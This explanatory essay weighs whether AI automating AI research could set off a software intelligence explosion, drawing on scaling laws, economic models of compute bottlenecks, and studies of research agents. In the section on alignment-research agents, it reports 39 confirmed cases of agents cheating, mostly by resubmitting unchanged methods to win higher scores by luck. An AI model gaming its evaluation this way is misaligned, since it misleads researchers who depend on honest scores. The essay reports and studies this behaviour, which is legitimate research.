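The Transformer owed more to reasoning. An LSTM has to process a text in order, so it can't make full use of chips that do many calculations at once. Since 2014, other researchers had been adding "attention", which lets a network draw directly on any earlier word, to such networks. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the sequential processing and kept the attention. They had good reason to expect faster training, but they had to test whether the model would translate well. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips.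 So the most valuable idea in the table came from an argument and some fairly small experiments, and nobody had to know in advance how far it would scale.

Researchers had a mathematical law for Chinchilla before they trained the model. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so with a fixed amount of compute a larger model has to train on less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a law to their experiments and concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

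Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use a model 10 times as large and 10 times as much text. By this rule, DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. The team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text, and it clearly outperformed Gopher.

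The law correctly predicted what researchers should build before they had built it. It summarized the results of hundreds of training runs and was not derived from a theory of how models learn. The earlier law shows how such a summary can fail. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistake partly to the small size of their models. The mistake was nearly undetectable in small, inexpensive experiments. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the older rule required only about 20 percent more compute than necessary for a run of 10²⁰ operations, but 3.7 times as much as necessary at the scale of 2023.

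### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned the board game Go without studying human games. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 after learning partly from records of expert play. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, and improved by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on expert games. That network predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

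In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to be saying that accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains in AI, but the program did better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was simpler than the earlier AlphaGo, and that a single laboratory had built it without assembling parts from many other companies.

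Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, but that these tools had never brought anyone close to a general mind. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new tool of this kind, but doubted it was anywhere near the last one needed.

Yudkowsky is right that the accumulated human knowledge was unnecessary, at least in Go, and Hanson's reply doesn't really dispute that. The design also owed a lot to a few ideas. DeepMind found that two changes to the network each added roughly 600 Elo points, and a player with a 600-point advantage wins about 97 percent of the time. One of those changes was to use a type of network that researchers at Microsoft had developed to recognize images.

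But AlphaGo Zero still learned from experience. It used none from humans and gathered far more of its own, playing 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, or about 19 every second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. Each game was an experiment with a clear result, and it took little computing because a computer can simulate a Go board perfectly. People on both sides of the debate could accept that AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, improved extremely fast because its trials were quick and needed little computing. An AI that designs other AI systems has no such simulator and generally has to train each new design to test it.

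Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models began with human text. More recently, developers have added a stage closer to AlphaGo Zero's method, in which a model attempts math or programming problems and a computer checks the answers. Patel and Han think many of the gains of the past two years came from this kind of training.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves one problem in ten will produce about 100 correct answers in 1,000 attempts, and training can make whatever led to them more likely. If it solves only one in a million, those attempts will probably produce no correct answers. Go avoids this difficulty because even a game between two very weak players has a winner. A language model usually gets its first successes from what it learned from human-written text.

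## Whether better thinking can replace computing power for experiments

If an AI company automated all of its research but couldn't get more chips, it would have far more thinking than before but the same computing power for experiments. Whether its progress kept accelerating would depend on how quickly improvements got harder to find and how well extra thinking could make up for the experiments it couldn't run. Economists have formulas for both, but the results depend heavily on what counts as an experiment.

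### How research could speed itself up

In the usual economic model of research, algorithmic efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F(L, K)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is research labor, from people or from AI systems, and K is experimental compute. F turns the two into a single amount of research effort. (The full equation also has a constant that sets the units, which doesn't affect the argument.)

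The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get to find as the easy ones run out. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = F^λ / A^β

If effort stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises.

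Now suppose that AI does all the research and never has to wait for an experiment. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort doubles too. The top of the fraction grows by a factor of 2^λ and the bottom by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

This r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

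Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After that, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one scenario, and one and a half times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
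|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the slower case r is about 0.6, and progress tapers off. In the faster case r is about 1.7, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research, measuring effort by the number of published papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, a shortage of computing power for experiments could easily slow it.

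### When the computing power stays fixed

Economists often write F in a form that lets them vary how easily one input replaces the other. With equal weights on labor and compute, it is

F(L, K) = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

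For example, set L and K to 1 today, so that F is also 1, and let ρ = −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. If labor increases tenfold and compute doesn't change, then

F = (½ × 10^(−0.2) + ½)^(−5) ≈ (0.815)^(−5) ≈ 2.8

Ten times the labor gives 2.8 times the research effort. As labor increases further, the first term approaches zero and F approaches (½)^(−5), or 32, which even an unlimited number of perfect researchers couldn't exceed. If ρ is −1, the limit is only 2.

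| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The rows hardly differ when labor grows tenfold but differ greatly when it grows a thousandfold. So an AI company could learn little from its first modest speed-up from AI about how large the speed-up could eventually become.

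Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware in each case. If σ is above 1, r must still be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labor's weight in F must be above 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, effort can't rise above its ceiling while improvements keep getting harder to find, so growth eventually slows whatever r is. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because human researchers could have set one off without AI.

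A ceiling doesn't rule out a dramatic burst of progress first. If λ is 1 and research runs at 32 times its present pace, a year of progress takes about 11 days. At twice the present pace, it takes six months. Cunningham and colleagues make the similar but more general point that feedback can be strong enough to sustain itself for a time, then weaken once a scarce input begins to limit it.

### What companies' spending suggests

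OpenAI's budget shows how much research currently depends on computing power. Press reports put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion is only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Epoch AI reports only the $5 billion total for training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two.

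Experiments therefore took between 40 and 90 percent of the total. The share is 40 percent if OpenAI's "research" label covers all of them, and 90 percent if they make up everything except the final runs. The 90 percent figure is certainly too high, because Denain and Wu note that the spending outside the final runs also paid for things like artificial training data. OpenAI expected its whole research and development compute budget to grow to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

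These totals don't show how well labor could replace experiments. To find out, Whitfill and Wu looked at how the mix of labor and compute changed as prices changed. If a company gets as much research as it can for its money, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/c)

where w is the cost of an employee and c is the cost of a unit of compute. Suppose that employees become twice as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 0, the company keeps using the same amount of compute per employee. If σ is 1, it uses twice as much, and if σ is 2.58, about six times as much.

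Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from cloud chip rental rates. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labor and compute very good substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models:

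E = x × K/T

T is the company's training compute, so K/T is the number of full-size runs its research compute could support. The number x is how many times smaller researchers can make an experiment and still learn what they need. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

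The two versions give different results because compute got much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. In the first version, the price of compute fell and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute were a good substitute for labor. In the second, each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, but companies didn't replace experiments with people.

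Neither result is very reliable. The most important quantity is research compute, and Whitfill and Wu had only a single report on it, which said that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second version can't show the effect of running more or fewer of them. The ratio also depends on what counts as training. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs, rather than a third as much. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

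The first version is also less robust than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute to account for better algorithms, which make each experiment cheaper, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, though only by about one standard error. They also point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed greatly. The study gives some reason to worry about a shortage of large experiments but can't establish how serious it would be.

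### A second estimate of the returns

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. They used the growth of OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022, and assumed that efficiency had grown at a steady rate. In that case r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort:

r = g_A / (s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L)

Each g is a continuous yearly growth rate. They took g_A to be 1.1, which means that efficiency triples every year. They took g_K to be 1.3 for experimental compute, based on OpenAI's spending, and g_L to be 0.85 for labor, based on its staff numbers. The weight s is the share of the research budget that goes to compute, because in a competitive market a company's spending on each input should reflect how much that input contributes. They estimated s at 0.67. So

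r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly at the threshold. But if experimental compute stops growing, only the labor part of research effort can still increase. With σ equal to 1, r then falls to

0.33 × 0.96 ≈ 0.32

At that level, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.6 times as long as the last, if researchers never duplicated each other's work. The same adjustment also brings all the estimates based on papers below 1.

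These figures are sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. Ho's more recent best guess for all stages of training is a tenfold gain each year, which would raise r to about 2.0 with growing compute and 0.66 with fixed compute. For r to exceed 1 with fixed compute, efficiency would have to have grown about 33-fold a year, which is near the top of the range Ho considers plausible. He and Whitfill also think their estimates of r may be too low, because their figures for OpenAI's inputs leave out academic researchers, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

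The ceilings in the earlier table give labor and compute equal weight. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. The ceilings may therefore be much lower than the table shows for a company that, like OpenAI, spends most of its research budget on chips.

### Why the ceiling might be higher

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. He gives a long list of replies to it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025).

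Davidson starts with an estimate that skeptics use, which researchers at Epoch AI had borrowed from American factories, where σ between workers and machines is about 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and with equal weights it means AI progress could never become more than about six times as fast. Davidson answers that factory studies usually cover cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while full automation would change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also tend to measure effects within about a year, before a business has had time to reorganize around its new workers, whereas AI systems that think quickly might reorganize a laboratory in days. AI researchers can also run a smaller experiment and extrapolate from it, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

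These are good reasons to distrust the factory estimates, but they don't provide a better number. Davidson bases his own estimate on the ceilings. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than 10 times, and fairly implausible that they would speed it up less than 30 times. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests on informed intuition rather than measurement, and draws partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor.

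He also replies that the economic studies count workers but don't measure the effect of workers getting smarter or thinking faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, a ceiling of six is too low, since people would reach it without superhuman help. But eight people's guesses about their own field are weak evidence.

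More capable researchers could get more from the same chips. Eth and Davidson suggest that such researchers would catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the important results were in, and compare each result with everything already known. Some of these savings have a limit. If half of a company's experiments waste computing power, eliminating the waste can at most double the number of useful ones, and if nine tenths do, it can at most multiply that number by ten. Better choices about what to test have no such obvious limit, because a researcher who understands the problem may need far fewer tests.

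Greenblatt answered Davidson's post by imagining a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would probably make much slower progress than OpenAI. Greenblatt thinks it would be strange if better researchers helped this much up to the level OpenAI happens to have and then almost stopped helping.

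Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against a low ceiling, but not a decisive one. A skeptic can make the coincidence less strange by pointing out that a company with idle chips would hire more people, and one whose people were waiting for chips would buy more chips. Companies therefore tend to end up with both inputs about equally scarce, and a large increase in only one of them might then not help much.

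### Cheaper experiments, or larger ones

Eth and Davidson question the assumption in the replies so far that the supply of experiments is fixed, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that kind.

When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to F double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. An explosion then requires only that r is above 1, even if labor can't replace experiments at all.

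But the argument fails if useful experiments have to keep up with the company's largest models. Suppose a company has enough compute to run 100 experiments, each using 1 percent as much as its largest training run. Better algorithms make the experimental models more capable, but they do the same for the largest model, so the company can still run only 100 experiments at 1 percent of full size. In the formula E = x × K/T, better algorithms raise the effective value of both K and T, and the gain cancels out.

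The company could avoid this by keeping its best model at the same level of capability for a while and using better algorithms only to run that model with less computing power. The number of AI researchers it had would grow rapidly, but they wouldn't get much smarter.

The remaining way to get more useful experiments is to increase x by learning more from smaller tests. Better thinking could most directly replace computing power in this way. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers could learn as much from tests a thousand times smaller still, the company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed and say their conclusions assume AI is no better than people at extrapolating.

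Davidson also argues from history that progress doesn't need large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments the world could run at close to full size has fallen. If progress depended on such experiments, he reasons, it should have slowed. One reader replied that the number needn't have fallen within a single company, which could spend half its compute on experiments at a thousandth of full size whether its models cost $1 million or $100 million. Davidson thinks companies' largest runs have outgrown their total compute too, though he isn't confident of this. The 2024 figures give this little support, since final runs still took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute.

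Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed". Their view carries some weight because the group includes Eth, Davidson and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest runs grow, but that it is unclear whether experiments do need this.

### Improvements that need large amounts of compute

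Small tests can replace large ones only if they reveal the best ideas. Josephson and his team therefore divided past improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help models of every size, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help little, or even do harm, until a model is large.

They tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, roughly a ninth of the original's size. Three compute-independent changes together improved results as much as using about 3.5 times the compute. One keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, another represents word order in a newer way, and the third makes better use of a chip's memory. Josephson estimates from published work that the gains from the major compute-dependent advances were 10 to 50 times or more. He suggests that such advances account for perhaps 99 percent of all gains so far.

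Josephson's best example of progress despite a chip shortage is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built while export controls limited its access to the most powerful chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on better chips for one of Meta's Llama models. Better algorithms made this possible, so a shortage of chips doesn't stop progress. But Josephson notes that the most valuable of those algorithms were compute-dependent, and DeepSeek still had enough chips to use them.

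He expects a fixed supply of chips to slow AI progress without stopping it, and thinks the speed of a takeoff depends on how easily AI can find more compute-dependent ideas. He accepts that companies don't need to test every idea at full size, but says that what a leading company calls a small experiment may use hundreds of the best chips, far more computing power than most researchers had a few years ago. On this view, Davidson's historical argument is weaker than it seems, because medium-sized experiments kept growing.

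A weakness of this division is that an idea can help most in large models and still be easy to notice in small ones. Josephson counts the Transformer as compute-dependent, but its advantage already showed in small tests, so an AI with a fixed stock of chips could have discovered it. Ideas like multi-query attention are harder to discover this way because their value is hard to see in small models. But a researcher who knew that large models would run short of memory could have worked out the benefit in advance. Josephson's team also tested only the first stage of training, and many recent gains have come from later stages, where experiments can be much smaller.

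### Forethought's forecasts

Two Forethought papers from 2025 turn these arguments into forecasts. Eth and Davidson first estimated r from how fast software had improved as the number of researchers grew. Their most relevant estimate was 1.4, for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. They put r between 1 and 4 after allowing for AI that gets more capable as well as more efficient, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stay fixed. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely", which depends on more efficient experiments and better extrapolation making up for much of the missing compute.

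Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered a scenario that begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They gave about a 60 percent chance that better software would then produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and hardware together. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone would require six years of software progress at the recent rate.

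The forecast depends partly on the initial speed-up. Replacing the researchers in this way gives the company 900 times as much labor, but Davidson and Houlden count it as about 230 times because many of the AI systems would duplicate each other's work. With σ equal to 1 and equal weights, that makes software progress about 15 times as fast. After also considering surveys and other estimates, they settled on a median speed-up of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.

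This part of the forecast doesn't depend much on the assumption that σ is 1. If ρ is −0.2, the same increase in labor makes progress about 7.5 times as fast, which is close to their median. If ρ is −0.4, as in the factory estimate, progress is still about 4.3 times as fast. So progress could still speed up a lot at first, even with a moderate shortage of compute.

Whether progress keeps accelerating after the jump depends on r, and there the treatment of compute matters much more. Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it in five steps:

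| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, from past data | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the first stage of training | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware, where easy gains remain | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple the estimate of r, and they are based on small experiments, studies of human productivity and a good deal of judgment. The third lowers it by only a quarter. Davidson and Houlden justify this partly by arguing that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest models. They say companies haven't been able to run a growing number of these, so past progress can't have depended on doing so. If Davidson and Houlden had instead cut r by two thirds, as Ho and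 Whitfill's calculation would suggest, and made the other adjustments in the same proportions, the final figure would be about 0.5 rather than 1.2, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their exact numbers, and their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. In his separate post on compute, Davidson allowed that σ could be below 1. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software would produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that would be five years of progress.

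*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how far AI labor can replace human labor but leaves the effect of experimental compute to future research, so it doesn't help narrow this range.

The forecasts also have to account for the months a final training run takes. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could make its next run a third as long and still get the benefit of ten times as much compute. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which companies do this, and it didn't change their main conclusion. But a company that shortens its runs gives up some of the increase in ability.

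## What AI systems that do research have shown so far

AI systems already outperform skilled people at research when a computer can score each attempt within minutes, largely because they can make so many attempts. They do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what to test and what the results mean.

### Tasks with quick, cheap scores

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make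 it 4 times as fast.

The figure of 52 depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between the two models is more informative. Timing a program takes less time and compute than almost any other experiment in AI research, and the older model could do it too, so the newer one probably had better ideas about what to rewrite. It may also have tried more versions, since newer models can work for longer on their own.

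AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, relies more explicitly on testing. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method it improved on. Anyone can check this result by doing the algebra. AlphaEvolve also made one routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened total training time by about 1 percent.

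On a small scale, AlphaEvolve combines cleverness with many trials, much as Yudkowsky imagined in his 2013 report, but it works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

In a larger project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. If the two people each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the score. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, which is a common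 problem with methods developed on small ones.

### The best of 150 attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on where such gains come from. In the study, AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in language models, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes or obeying disguised harmful requests.

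Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on several tests. The agents could see each other's code and scores, but couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the winning method also improved the model's score on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

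For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. However, the researchers couldn't revise their methods after seeing a score, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150. Even if all 150 worked equally well and only random noise separated their scores, the top one would come out about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. (In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the team confirmed, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck.) Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and AI.

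The agents' methods worked, but new ideas seem to have contributed little. Of their methods for correcting a model's tendency to agree with the user, 98 percent built on one approach that other researchers had published in 2023. The agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their methods stayed flat or shrank slightly. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 that didn't. In two further runs, the agents could use only methods that another AI judged novel. Those methods scored at least as well as the ordinary ones, but one of them did worse in a later audit of the model's behavior.

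Existing knowledge may have mattered more. When the team removed the survey of earlier research from one experiment, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4 percent. Preventing them from reading each other's results lowered the figure from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. These comparisons rest on single runs, so they are only suggestive, but they fit Hanson's view that what a mind knows matters more than any clever trick.

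An AI can therefore make a lot of progress with familiar ideas if its tests are quick. The search for each fault took about 75 chip-hours of training, half an hour for each of 150 methods. If every test had taken a week, with five running at a time, the same search would have taken 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect slow tests to become a problem, because some faults may show up only when an AI has been working for days. They suggest training another AI to predict which methods will succeed, so that agents can save the slow tests for the most promising ones.

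The team also tried something closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. A weaker AI therefore did much of one step in producing a stronger one. But that step improved the model's behavior rather than its ability, and only a gain in ability would help with the next round of research.

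### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems that have no automatic score. The problems were the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

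They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing setups, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own, so the agents didn't fail for lack of initial ideas.

The agents went wrong when they tested those ideas. They used small, artificial or hand-picked data, and gave up on a hypothesis as soon as one of these weak tests went badly. One agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which one grader called "a huge leap". The other agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different directions but settled on one after five.

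Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so they didn't run short of resources. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the work wasn't good enough, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims when they needed a better experiment. They lacked the judgment to see which experiment would answer the question. An AI would need this judgment to replace many experiments with a few good ones, so the result is evidence that today's systems can't do that yet.

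Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the first model or its software had caused the problems. This agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset to work with. But it used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

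Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. The graders had also spent months on their own approaches and might have preferred them. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the agents' own AI reviewers found many of the same faults, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. It's less clear how long the result will hold, because the team hadn't yet tested some of the newest models.

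AI judgment seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026.

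However, the human had chosen badly in all of these moments. In a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Choosing a better next step is also easier than deciding to abandon a week's work, which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment never did.

AI companies may be able to make rapid progress without much judgment of this kind. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that researchers spend the time between them making models larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Hanson had a similar picture of progress and took it as a reason to expect a slow takeoff, but Anthropic points out that a long series of small tests is the kind of work that AI now does best.

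Anthropic's argument is plausible for gains that come from small improvements. But Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch to the Transformer produced 72 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023. If future gains are as concentrated, an AI that can make small improvements but can't find the next big idea would miss the largest source of progress.

### Where quick scores run out

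Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to speed up first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. They think AI might solve long-standing mathematical problems while making slow progress in messier subjects. Anthropic also accepts that, even with more intelligence, no one can learn early what a drug does over decades of use.

AI research contains both kinds of problem. This could lead to what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of a system that are easy to test and then has to wait for the rest.

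To see how a spurt ends, suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes the first stage 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5 percent as much computing power as before. The whole process is therefore less than twice as efficient, and further work on the first stage would achieve almost nothing. The chip also limits some improvements, since a routine that already uses half of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

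### What AI companies measure

Most figures that AI companies publish about automation describe how much work AI does, which can rise much faster than progress. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026. By the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer there was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code.

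In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

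A newer measure is meant to cover the whole research process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes how Anthropic divided its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic rated the tasks with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks changed.

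OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing power used by AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, but its growth suggests that OpenAI's researchers find these systems worth a good deal of computing power that they could have used for experiments.

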